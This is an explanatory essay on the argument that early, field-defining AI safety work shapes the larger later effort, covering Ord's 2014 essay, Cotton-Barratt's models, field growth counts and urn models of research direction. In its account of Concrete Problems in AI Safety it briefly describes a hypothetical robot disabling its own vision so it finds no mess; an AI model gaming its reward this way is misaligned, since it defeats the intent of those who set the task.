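# The multiplier argument for early, field-defining AI safety work

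## What the argument claims

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical part, AI alignment, tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Governments now take an interest in the field. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts reviewed the evidence. Researchers still disagree about which work counts as AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, counts only work on catastrophic risks, whereas *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for including any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias and privacy.

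Proponents of the multiplier argument hold that AI safety work done while the field is still very small shapes what a much larger group of people later works on. They conclude that the value of this early work can far exceed its share of the total effort.

### Field-defining work

The argument applies mainly to field-defining work, meaning work that provides the concepts, problem lists, measurements, methods or tools that later researchers start from.

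Field-defining work can take the form of a list of problems. In 2016, public discussion of AI accidents focused heavily on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set that scenario aside and listed five problems that researchers could already study by experiment, illustrating them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask people about every object before throwing it out, so it has to behave well with little supervision (scalable oversight). It must not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift). *Mind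 the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treated the list as the point where philosophical worries became a technical agenda, and traced later lines of work back to it. Its account is a few sentences long and does not estimate what researchers would have done without the list.

A measurement can play the same role. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimated each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it completes with 50% probability. For the best systems of early 2025 this was around 110 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the plot of these figures helped catalyse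 calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The two statisticians also found a distortion in the measure, which anyone who adopted it inherited. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

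Training methods spread in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs people prefer. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of events in the field up to June 2026, traces the method from *Concrete Problems* to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues. Its proxy count of RLHF papers rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time the method was standard practice across machine learning. The count is good evidence that the method spread, but it doesn't measure whether AI became safer as a result.

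### The share-of-effort baseline

The share-of-effort baseline is the simplest way to value a piece of work: by its proportion of all the effort people ever spend on the problem. Suppose people will spend 10,000 researcher-years on AI safety before the problem has to be solved, where a researcher-year is one person working full time for one year. The early field contributes 50 of these, including 2 from two people who each spend a year writing a list of problems. On the baseline, their work is worth 0.02% of the value of the whole effort, the same as 2 researcher-years spent at any other time or on any other part of the problem.

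Proponents of the multiplier argument reject this baseline because it treats each researcher-year as independent of the others. Suppose that the list leads 1% of the later effort, roughly 100 researcher-years, to move from a dead end to work of average usefulness. The list took 2 researcher-years to produce and has added the equivalent of 100. The multiplier is the value of a piece of early work divided by the value of the same labour spent directly on the problem, which here is 50. If the people who moved were already doing useful work and the list made them a tenth more productive, the gain is 10 researcher-years and the multiplier is 5. The list breaks even if it moves 2 later researcher-years out of a dead end, or about one in every 5,000.

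The arithmetic is easy, and it is only as good as the 1%. Nobody observes that figure directly.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. A much larger effort will follow. People will later spend many times more researcher-years on AI safety than they have spent so far.
2. Newcomers adopt the early ideas. A good part of the later effort starts from the concepts, problems or methods that the early field produced.
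3. The problem stays continuous. What later researchers face resembles the early problem closely enough for the early work to apply.
4. Nobody else would soon have done the work.
5. The direction is better than the default, meaning better than what the newcomers would otherwise have worked on.

According to the argument, a researcher-year of field-defining work done while the field is small is worth more, possibly many times more, than a researcher-year spent directly on the problem.

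Adoption, continuity and a better direction are all necessary for early work to have a multiplier through steering, which means changing what later effort is spent on. If newcomers ignore the list, if the problem it describes has since disappeared, or if it directs people to work they would have done anyway, the later effort is no better than it would have been. None of the three conditions has to hold completely, and in the example above 1% was enough.

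The premises that the later effort will be much larger and that nobody else would soon do the work are needed, as worded, only for a large multiplier. Some later effort must exist, but even if it totaled 200 researcher-years instead of 9,950, moving 1% of them out of a dead end would redirect 2 researcher-years, as many as were spent on the list. Now suppose somebody else would have written the same list two years later. If the later effort runs at about 500 researcher-years annually, the early list makes a difference to only about 1,000 of them, and the multiplier falls from 50 to 5. It falls to zero only if the other list would have appeared without any delay.

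Early work can also make the later effort larger. This requires fewer assumptions, because the additional people don't have to share the early ideas, as long as they would not have joined otherwise and their work does some good.

80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, which is evidence for a larger effort. It is harder to judge whether early work steers that effort in a better direction, and this is the only premise whose failure can make the multiplier negative. A list that moves 100 researcher-years from average work into a dead end has a multiplier of minus 50, and in that case wider adoption makes things worse. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* attributes the similarity of people's background worldviews partly to the small number of people who first drew attention to the issue. The post suggests that if everyone's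 first exposure involved a sudden leap to superhuman AI, that picture may influence the intuitions even of those who reject it. Some critics regard the field's impact so far as mostly negative, for example because it advertised the economic potential of AI. Whether a new direction is better also depends on how AI safety is defined, which is disputed. A list that draws people from privacy research to catastrophic risk is an improvement on one definition and may be a loss on the other.

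### Ord's essay of 2014

The argument comes mainly from *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short essay by the philosopher Toby Ord dated 3 July 2014. In it, Ord asked when labour does most to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Ord's first consideration, people's nearsightedness about time, favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most important risk, that she chose the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. These are failures of continuity, lead time and direction. The economist Robin Hanson has made a broader case for waiting,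 based on similar worries.

Ord weighed several reasons to act early against nearsightedness. Correcting the course of a misdirected effort brings a larger benefit the sooner it happens (course setting). Skills and well-run organisations keep bringing benefits, so it is better to acquire them early (self-improvement). Labour can also produce more labour. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred later hours, though this growth levels off once the people most open to the cause have joined (growth). Some research has to proceed in stages, so a crowd of researchers who arrive late cannot fully make up for lost time (serial depth). Ord was least certain of this last factor, because the business examples that came to mind involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

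Ord roughly estimated that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth, or on pointing the effort in a better direction, might be worth ten times as much as that later research. Together, these guesses imply that a year of work in 2014 would be about a hundred times as valuable if spent on growth or direction rather than on specific research. Ord gave no model to support them and called for more research, including quantitative models.

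The value of an early project therefore depends largely on what kind of work it is. A technical paper from 2016 looks like specific research, which Ord considers less valuable when done early. But he notes that early technical work can also reveal whether a risk is credible, give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and help with fundraising. In those cases, its value comes from its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. The multiplier argument for field-defining research treats this exception as the main case. Amodei and colleagues did not solve the five problems they listed, so if the list was very valuable, its value came from what other people did with it.

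*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a 2017 post by a recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, soon put the claim more directly. The post, since marked as no longer endorsed, described "disentanglement research", which turns vague and tangled questions into ones that other researchers can work on. It predicted that progress of this kind would create jobs for "dozens or hundreds of other researchers and implementers". The evidence was thin, mostly the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose analysis had produced questions that others could study.

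Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, accepted that early research has large indirect value, but guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product, in the expertise, credibility, networks and careers that the research builds. Dafoe argued that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, drafted many years ahead, was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that the people who drafted it would be better prepared when the time came. If Dafoe is right, much of the multiplier comes through people, and the continuity premise matters less than it seems to, because people, unlike documents, can adapt when the problem changes.

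### Arguments that resemble it

One defence of early work that is easy to confuse with the multiplier argument is that the first researchers in a field find the easiest results. This may well be true, but it does not make early work more valuable when a large effort is on its way, because later researchers would otherwise find those results. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models a problem of unknown difficulty by assuming that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. An extra unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is the total devoted by the time a solution is needed. Nearsightedness aside, the order in which people do the work makes no difference.

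Another argument, with almost the same name, is about recruitment. Bergal, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, sets out what people often call "the multiplier effect argument": a person who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, adds that this depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily such friends can be persuaded. Recruitment multiplies the quantity of labour, even if the friend later disagrees with the recruiter about everything except the importance of the problem. A problem list can instead change what a thousand people work on without recruiting any of them.

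The last reason is insurance, which was Cotton-Barratt's reply to Ord. Many people will be able to work on dangers that arrive late, but if advanced AI arrives soon, only those already present can do anything about it. Early technical work aimed at that scenario therefore makes up a larger share of a smaller total. Cotton-Barratt compared an hour of work on AI arriving within 20 years with an hour on AI arriving 20 to 70 years out, using estimates from a handful of colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying these makes work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable, assuming that present work has no influence on how much others do later. A second model assumed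 that extra work now raises all future work in proportion, and it made work on the late scenario about 1.5 times as valuable. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse either result.

Those two models differ in the same way as insurance and the multiplier. Insurance is worth most when there is no time for a larger effort to form, which is when the first premise fails. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers the same trade-off with newer dates. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, few others will have worked on the risks, whereas full automation in 2035 would leave years for money, researchers and insight to compound. The note tentatively advises researchers and policymakers who can start direct work immediately to concentrate on the shorter horizon, and suggests that funders probably have more leverage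 on the longer one.

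## Early work that makes the later effort larger

The growth effect is the increase in later effort that early work causes. Estimating its size requires a rule for how much a larger effort improves the chance of solving the problem, and a figure for how many later researcher-years one early researcher-year brings about. Cotton-Barratt has proposed both. The rule holds up fairly well, but the figure rests on the deliberately extreme assumption that the field's growth comes entirely from work people have already done.

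### Logarithmic returns

Some problems are so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate their difficulty to within a factor of ten. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt gives fusion power and a concrete description of human values as examples. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can work out roughly what it would cost.

Cotton-Barratt treats such a problem as having a fixed difficulty, D. Work achieves nothing until the total reaches D, at which point the problem is completely solved. Nobody knows D in advance, so the useful quantity is the probability that a given amount of work will be enough. As a rough test of whether we are deeply ignorant about D, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should hold more than 30% of the probability.

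Someone that ignorant has little reason to favour one tenfold range over the next. Suppose, then, that D lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with a quarter of the probability in each of the four tenfold ranges. An effort of 1,000 researcher-years has a one-in-two chance of success, and an effort of 10,000 has a three-in-four chance. In general, for a total effort of x,

chance of success = ln(x / lowest D) / ln(highest D / lowest D)

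and one more researcher-year adds 1/x divided by the logarithm on the bottom, which is about 9.2 in this example. At a total of 1,000 researcher-years, one more adds about 0.011 percentage points. At 10,000 it adds a tenth of that. Each doubling of the total adds the same 7.5 points wherever it starts, which is why people call this pattern logarithmic returns.

Other starting assumptions lead to nearly the same rule. A person who knows nothing about the scale of a problem can use a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very high difficulties. After x units of work without success, the next unit has an α/x chance of success, where α is a constant that sets the thickness of the tail. The rule fails when people know something about the limits on how much work is needed. If a project includes 1,000 researcher-years of unavoidable routine work, no smaller effort can finish it. If a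 slow but certain method would take 100,000 researcher-years, much of the probability is concentrated at that total.

The all-or-nothing picture fits AI safety badly because the field has many problems. In a companion post on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt extends the rule to fields whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude. The extension assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many problems as the last, so each doubling of effort yields roughly the same benefit. The result changes only slightly if researchers know nothing about difficulty and work on everything in parallel. In one spreadsheet example, with 100 problems that each take 5% more work than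 the one before, the return on extra work after 1,000 units was about a quarter of the return after 200, compared with a fifth under strictly logarithmic returns.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety was near its beginning when he wrote. But x is the total effort by the time people need a solution, so the field's small size early on is less of a problem than it seems, as long as the effort eventually reaches the middle range.

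### The fixed-effort model and the growth model

In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt applies this rule to two versions of the AI safety problem: AI-soon, S (within 20 years), and AI-later, L (20 to 70 years out). The value v of one extra unit of work on a version is the probability p that people will face it times the chance m that the extra unit solves it. Under logarithmic returns, m is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work the problem receives before people need the answer. Cotton-Barratt then multiplies by n, the relevance of present work to the eventual problem, to allow for nearsightedness.

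In the fixed-effort model, where present work does not change how much others do later, dividing the value of AI-soon work by the value of AI-later work gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The last ratio is the other way up because extra work is worth less on a problem that will receive more of it.

In the growth model, the total work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever already exists. Let h be the total that a problem has received so far. One extra unit raises h by a fraction 1/h, and the total stays higher by that same fraction for as long as the growth continues. If people add 1% today, the total at the deadline is also 1% higher. Under logarithmic returns an extra 1% is worth the same at any scale, so the value of the extra unit is proportional to 1/h and does not depend on when the deadline falls. This gives

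v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave these estimates of the four ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of facing each version | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work to each version | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work each receives before the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
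| h(L)/h(S) | Work each had received by 2015 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 in the fixed-effort model, which favours AI-soon, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 in the growth model, which favours AI-later. Using the lowest and then the highest estimate for every ratio gives a range of 0.12 to 153 in the fixed-effort model and 0.17 to 17 in the growth model. The eight people who estimated the probabilities had discussed them beforehand, but the other estimates were made without discussion.

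Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that AI-later work is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work. He cautioned that his results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

According to the report, the value of extra work depends on 1/r, so 1/r is the right quantity to average over possible futures. Futures with little work dominate that average. Suppose the later total is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. The average total is 50,500, but an extra unit of direct work is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 2,000. Someone who is only fairly confident that a large effort is coming should therefore value direct work now a good deal more than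 the expected size of that effort suggests.

### What one early researcher-year is worth in the growth model

Cotton-Barratt used the growth model to compare AI-soon and AI-later scenarios, but the model also gives a multiplier for early work. If total researcher-years grow from h today to R by the deadline, and all of that growth comes from work already done, then one extra researcher-year today leads to R/h researcher-years by the deadline.

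In the earlier example, a field has done 50 researcher-years of work and will have done 10,000 by the time people need a solution. One more researcher-year now raises the current total by 2%, to 51, and the final total by 2%, to 10,200, so the multiplier is 200. If difficulty is spread between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, the extra work adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 0.001 points for a researcher-year of direct work that influences nobody.

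The multiplier falls quickly as the field grows. It is 20 once the field has done 500 researcher-years of work, and 2 after 5,000. The Global Priorities Project's *How valuable is movement growth?* reaches the same conclusion with a different model, which tracks how many people know about a movement and how favourably they regard it. While a movement is young, effects on growth are a key consideration in choosing between activities, and direct work is usually better once the movement is relatively mature.

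A multiplier of 200 is suspect because applying it to all 50 early researcher-years accounts for the entire final total of 10,000. That would mean none of the total came from later researchers' own reasons for joining, AI becoming more important, or governments and companies deciding to spend money. A less extreme version of the model adds a variable s, the percentage by which the final total rises when today's total rises by 1%. The multiplier is then s × R/h, and the growth model is the case where s = 1. In the example, s = 0.5 gives a multiplier of 100 and s = 0.1 gives 20. At s = 0.005 the multiplier is 1, so the growth effect alone matches direct work.

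Cotton-Barratt also calls the assumption of unending exponential growth unrealistic, but that assumption matters less. A field that doubles every three years takes about a month to grow by 2%, so an early 2% addition puts it about a month ahead of schedule. If the field then levels off at 1,000 people, the lead adds a month of their work by the deadline, or roughly 85 researcher-years. That is less than 200 but still a large return on one researcher-year.

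So the size of the growth effect depends mainly on R/h and s. Head counts give some idea of R/h, but the evidence on s is much weaker.

### How fast the field has grown

The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists organisations and estimates the full-time staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Its total is about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical AI safety and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy. The same author's count for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 others.

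Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, which is probably too high, because the newer dataset includes more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022. The author also fitted growth rates to the new data, getting 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for other staff. Projecting these rates back from 2025 gives about 570 people in 2022 and overall growth of about 25% a year. That growth rate is probably too low, because the dataset treats every organisation as if it had always had its 2025 staff, so Google DeepMind's 30 technical safety researchers count from 2010 onwards. A commenter who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and the author agreed that the dataset's figure of about 50 was too high. The guess fits 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few dozen full-time people in 2017.

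Newer figures depend heavily on what is counted as safety work. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* put the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand". Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at probably around 1,000. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staffing at AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis had counted 15 technical and 10 governance staff. OpenAI may well have hired in the meantime, but the gap is so large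 that most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety work.

The head counts allow a rough estimate of R/h. Steady growth from 40 people in 2017 to 1,100 in 2025 adds up to a little over 3,000 researcher-years. If the field had done about 100 by the end of 2015, which is a guess, the total grew about thirtyfold in ten years. If all of that growth had come from within the field, each researcher-year before 2016 would have led to about 30 by 2025. If s is a quarter, the figure is about 8. The final total would have to reach about 90,000 researcher-years for a researcher-year at the end of 2025 to have the same growth multiplier.

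### Whether growth comes from within

The shape of the growth curve doesn't show how much of the growth the early field caused, because the curve would be exponential whether the field drove its own growth or grew along with a booming industry. Another commenter on the 2025 analysis cited figures suggesting that research on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than technical safety research.

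Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied the histories of ten academic fields that aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines, quantum computing and AI itself. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. For each year, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as early prototypes or a network of researchers in regular contact. Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits took 5 years and cultured meat took 63.

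In these histories, early work often mattered, but rarely through steady compounding. DNA nanotechnology came closest. One persistent researcher produced good results from the 1980s into the 2000s, until the field had enough open directions for others to join. RNA vaccines had promising early results, then ran into safety problems that two dedicated scientists did most to solve. Quantum computing had a small group of theorists in 1993. Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, appeared in 1994 and attracted huge interest. Snodin and Kinniment judged the field self-sustaining by 1996. In fusion, a false news report in 1951 led governments to think they were falling behind. A single result can therefore be worth far more than the average researcher-year, and an event nobody in the field planned can have a similar effect.

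Growth can also fail to start. Two of the ten fields, atomically precise manufacturing and a programme for repairing the damage of ageing, had not become self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. Both had received at least a million dollars a year, in 1990 prices, of failure-tolerant funding for a decade or more. Neither had early prototypes, and both faced pushback from mainstream scientists. Snodin and Kinniment thought cultured meat could also have faded into obscurity as late as 2010, when the Dutch government had recently cut its funding. In the growth model, every unit of early work enlarges the later total, so the model cannot describe fields where growth fails to start.

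The study is modest evidence. The two researchers usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field and relied heavily on Wikipedia and web searches. The same person judged both the factors and the year a field became self-sustaining. The researchers favoured large fields, which makes success look more common than it is, and found the failures partly through their own social circles. Snodin says the patterns do not establish causes. Unlike these fields, AI safety also has no single device to build.

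AI safety has had help from outside the field. In the 2025 head count, the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together account for about 135 people, an eighth of the total. Governments created all three in 2023 or 2024. Growth in non-technical work also sped up around 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT brought a surge of interest in AI. Early safety researchers may have helped persuade governments to create these bodies, but the public attention that followed ChatGPT is at least as plausible a cause.

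There is better evidence that the existing field limits how quickly newcomers can become useful. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said there were plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, and that even with funding, a senior researcher could mentor only so many people before supervision got worse. The findings summarise interview impressions, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. If the findings are right, an early researcher who stays and becomes a mentor raises the limit on how fast the field can grow later, which is close to what the growth model assumes. At the leading AI companies, however, the people who build safety measures into products come largely from existing engineering staff, so that part of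 the effort can expand quickly without many mentors from the older field.

### Evidence from recruitment

Recruitment is the most direct way for early work to produce later work, and Bergal has collected the most evidence about it. In 2020 and 2023, the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed, unprompted, the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named an effective altruism conference.

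The survey shows that people in the field credit these programmes, but not that the programmes brought them into it. It covered only people who were already in the field or close to it, so it missed those who attended a university group and then chose an unrelated career, and those the programmes put off. The respondents were also explaining their own careers in hindsight, to the team whose grants the survey was meant to help evaluate. With four answers per respondent, the same career can count as a success for a university group, a conference and a book.

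It is harder to know what these people would have done otherwise. Suppose an organiser spends a month persuading someone to join the field, and the recruit works in it for 20 years. The organiser's month has added 240 months of work, or only 24 if the recruit would have joined two years later anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, describes his own case in Bergal's post. He would probably have found a way into AI governance regardless, but a grant and a fellowship made that happen much sooner.

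Some of the individual stories do look like the compounding in the growth model. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. Hobbhahn later did a machine-learning PhD to prepare for AI safety work, joined the MATS programme in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which had about 19 people in the 2025 head count. Bergal picked the people in these stories because they were doing work she considered high-impact, so the stories show what recruitment can do at its best.

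Bergal thinks many new hires at larger safety organisations would do more good in recruitment and field-building. She says she has no rigorous way to compare recruitment with direct work, and bases this view on her own judgment and that of some colleagues. She accepts that recruitment and field-building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting key ideas to the public, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She thinks the benefits have substantially outweighed these harms.

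Field-defining research plays a small part in the survey. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, influenced 11% of respondents, and Bostrom's influenced 4%. No technical paper appears among the common answers. Papers may still help recruit people indirectly by giving university groups something to read and programmes projects to offer. *How valuable is movement growth?* repeats Ord's point that direct work can give an area credibility. It suggests that when an area looks promising but has no track record, direct work that demonstrates its promise may be among the most effective ways to attract people. A technical paper could therefore enlarge the later effort even if it persuades few readers to change careers, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

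## Early work that redirects the later effort

Early work can steer the later effort as well as enlarge it. According to *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, small efforts today may change a larger future community's focus, the clarity of its research agenda, who joins it and how outsiders see it.

The size of the steering effect depends on how newcomers choose their work, so a model of the effect has to start with that choice. The numbers in the models below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of AI safety.

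### If every newcomer copies someone

Suppose 20 researchers work on a problem, ten in direction A and ten in direction B. One more person joins A, which now has 11 of the 21. Each later newcomer picks an existing researcher at random and works in the same direction.

The next newcomer joins A with probability 11/21, or about 52%. The expected number in A is then 11 + 11/21, which is 11/21 of 22. The same calculation applies to every later arrival, so A's expected share stays at 11/21 however large the field becomes. At 1,021 people, A has about 535 on average, 24 more than an even split. If the 21st researcher would otherwise have joined B, their choice of A adds about 49 people to A on average.

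This process is a Pólya urn. In the standard version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Pemantle (2007) reports in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that Pólya had the spread of infectious disease in mind, among other things. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) recalls in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* that he learned of the urn in 1981 from the biologist Joel Cohen, who had written about it as a metaphor for how historical accidents shape later structures. Arthur was studying increasing returns, where a product or technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

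A Pólya urn settles at a stable share, but that share varies widely from run to run. Starting from 11 against 10, the final share of A has a mean of 52.4% and a standard deviation of about 10.6 percentage points. At 1,021 people, the standard deviation is about 108 people, more than four times the 24 that the early arrival added. A reasonable chance of noticing the difference would require about 160 runs of the field's history with the extra person and 160 without. AI safety has only one history, so nobody can infer the steering effect from the field's present composition.

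### If only some newcomers copy

Few newcomers copy blindly. Let the copying share, a, be the fraction of newcomers who take their direction from what the field already does, while the rest choose independently. If independent choosers are equally likely to pick either direction, then

chance that a newcomer joins A = a × (A's current share) + (1 − a) × ½.

Now count the extra people in A, meaning the number above an even split. After the 21st researcher joins, this is half a person, since A has 11 and an even split would be 10.5. Each newcomer adds, on average, a × (extra people ÷ field size). A 1% increase in the size of the field therefore raises the number of extra people by a%. When the field grows from n to N people,

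extra people in A ≈ 0.5 × (N/n)^a.

| Copying share a | Extra people in A at 1,021 | Shift in A's share | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2.4 points | 108 people |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 points | 31 people |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 points | 16 people |

The effect falls steeply. If half of the newcomers copy, the early arrival adds about a seventh as many people as under full copying.

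Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Strong limit theorems for step-reinforced random walks*, study a more general form of this rule, which they trace to Simon's attempt to explain why power laws appear in so many kinds of data. They prove that for any copying share below 1, the average of all the choices converges to the average of the independent ones. In the field, A's share therefore eventually returns to whatever independent choosers would pick. Pemantle gives an example that strikes many people as wrong, in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. The urn still ends up half red and half black, even though the copying share is 0.998.

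But "eventually" can mean a very long time. The shift in A's share halves each time the field grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1−a)), which is 4 when a = 0.5 and about 1,000 when a = 0.9. In Pemantle's urn, the factor is roughly 2^500. At a = 0.9, two-thirds of the original shift remains when the field reaches 1,021 people. So the theorem does little to reduce the importance of an early turn, whether right or wrong.

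Baur and Bertoin (2016), in *Elephant Random Walks and their connection to Pólya-type urns*, locate the point at which early choices stop mattering in the long run. Their model is a walker who remembers every past step, picks one at random, and then repeats it or does the opposite. Let a be the copying share, meaning the probability of repeating minus the probability of doing the opposite. After N steps, the expected gap between the two directions grows as N^a, while gaps due to chance grow roughly as the square root of N. The first steps therefore leave a lasting trace only if a is above one half; otherwise chance outweighs them. This threshold matters to a historian explaining why a field looks as it does, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to do a piece of early work, because the expected number of extra people the work brings in is positive on both sides of it.

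The assumption that independent choosers pick A half the time suits two directions that everyone already knows about, but some field-defining work opens a direction that nobody else would have thought of. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) includes a process that fits this case. Each newcomer copies a random predecessor with a fixed probability and otherwise does something else, so nobody comes to A independently. If one person in a field of 21 starts A, the expected number of people in A once the field has grown to 1,021 is about 49 if all newcomers copy, 7 if half do, and 1 if none do. These figures are twice those for two known directions, because without the founder nobody would be in A.

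Early work can also change how independent choosers decide, for example by showing that a problem is more tractable than it looked. Suppose a paper raises the chance that they pick A from 50% to 52%. For any copying share below 1, A's share then drifts towards 52% and stays there as the field grows, and copying only slows the drift. This is arguably the better kind of steering, since it gives people a reason for their choice.

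### If a lead attracts newcomers

In the Pólya urn, a newcomer's chance of joining A equals A's share of the field. Arthur found this too restrictive for markets, where a product with 60% of customers may attract far more than 60% of new ones. He wanted to let the chance be any function of the current share.

Pemantle discusses one such function, in which each newcomer consults three researchers at random and follows the majority. When A has 11 of 21 researchers, the next newcomer joins it with probability 53.6%, only slightly more than in the urn. When A has 60%, the probability is 65%. Because the leading direction attracts newcomers at a rate above its current share, its lead tends to grow, and eventually virtually the whole field works in one direction.

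Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives a reason why newcomers might behave like this even when each of them chooses sensibly. Two kinds of adopter arrive in random order and equal numbers, one naturally preferring technology A and the other technology B. Both technologies improve as more people use them. Once A is far enough ahead, even people who naturally prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on.

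In a version for researchers, suppose earlier researchers in a direction attract newcomers because they bring tools, colleagues and jobs, and a newcomer's natural preference counts as much as ten of them. Once one direction leads by 11 people, every later newcomer joins it. If the field starts with ten people in each direction, A wins half the time. If it starts with 11 in A and ten in the other, A reaches a lead of 11 first with probability 12/22, or about 55%. On average, the extra early researcher adds about 44 people to A by the time the field has 1,021, compared with 24 in the urn. Nearly all of this comes from the 4.5 percentage point increase in A's chance of attracting all later newcomers.

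Supervision is a plausible source of increasing returns in AI safety. People MATS interviewed said that senior mentors were scarce, and a junior researcher can find a mentor only in a direction where some already work. Expectations could add to the effect. Arthur (1989) notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of the model, that adopters' expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A student who expects most future jobs to be in one direction has a reason to train for it now.

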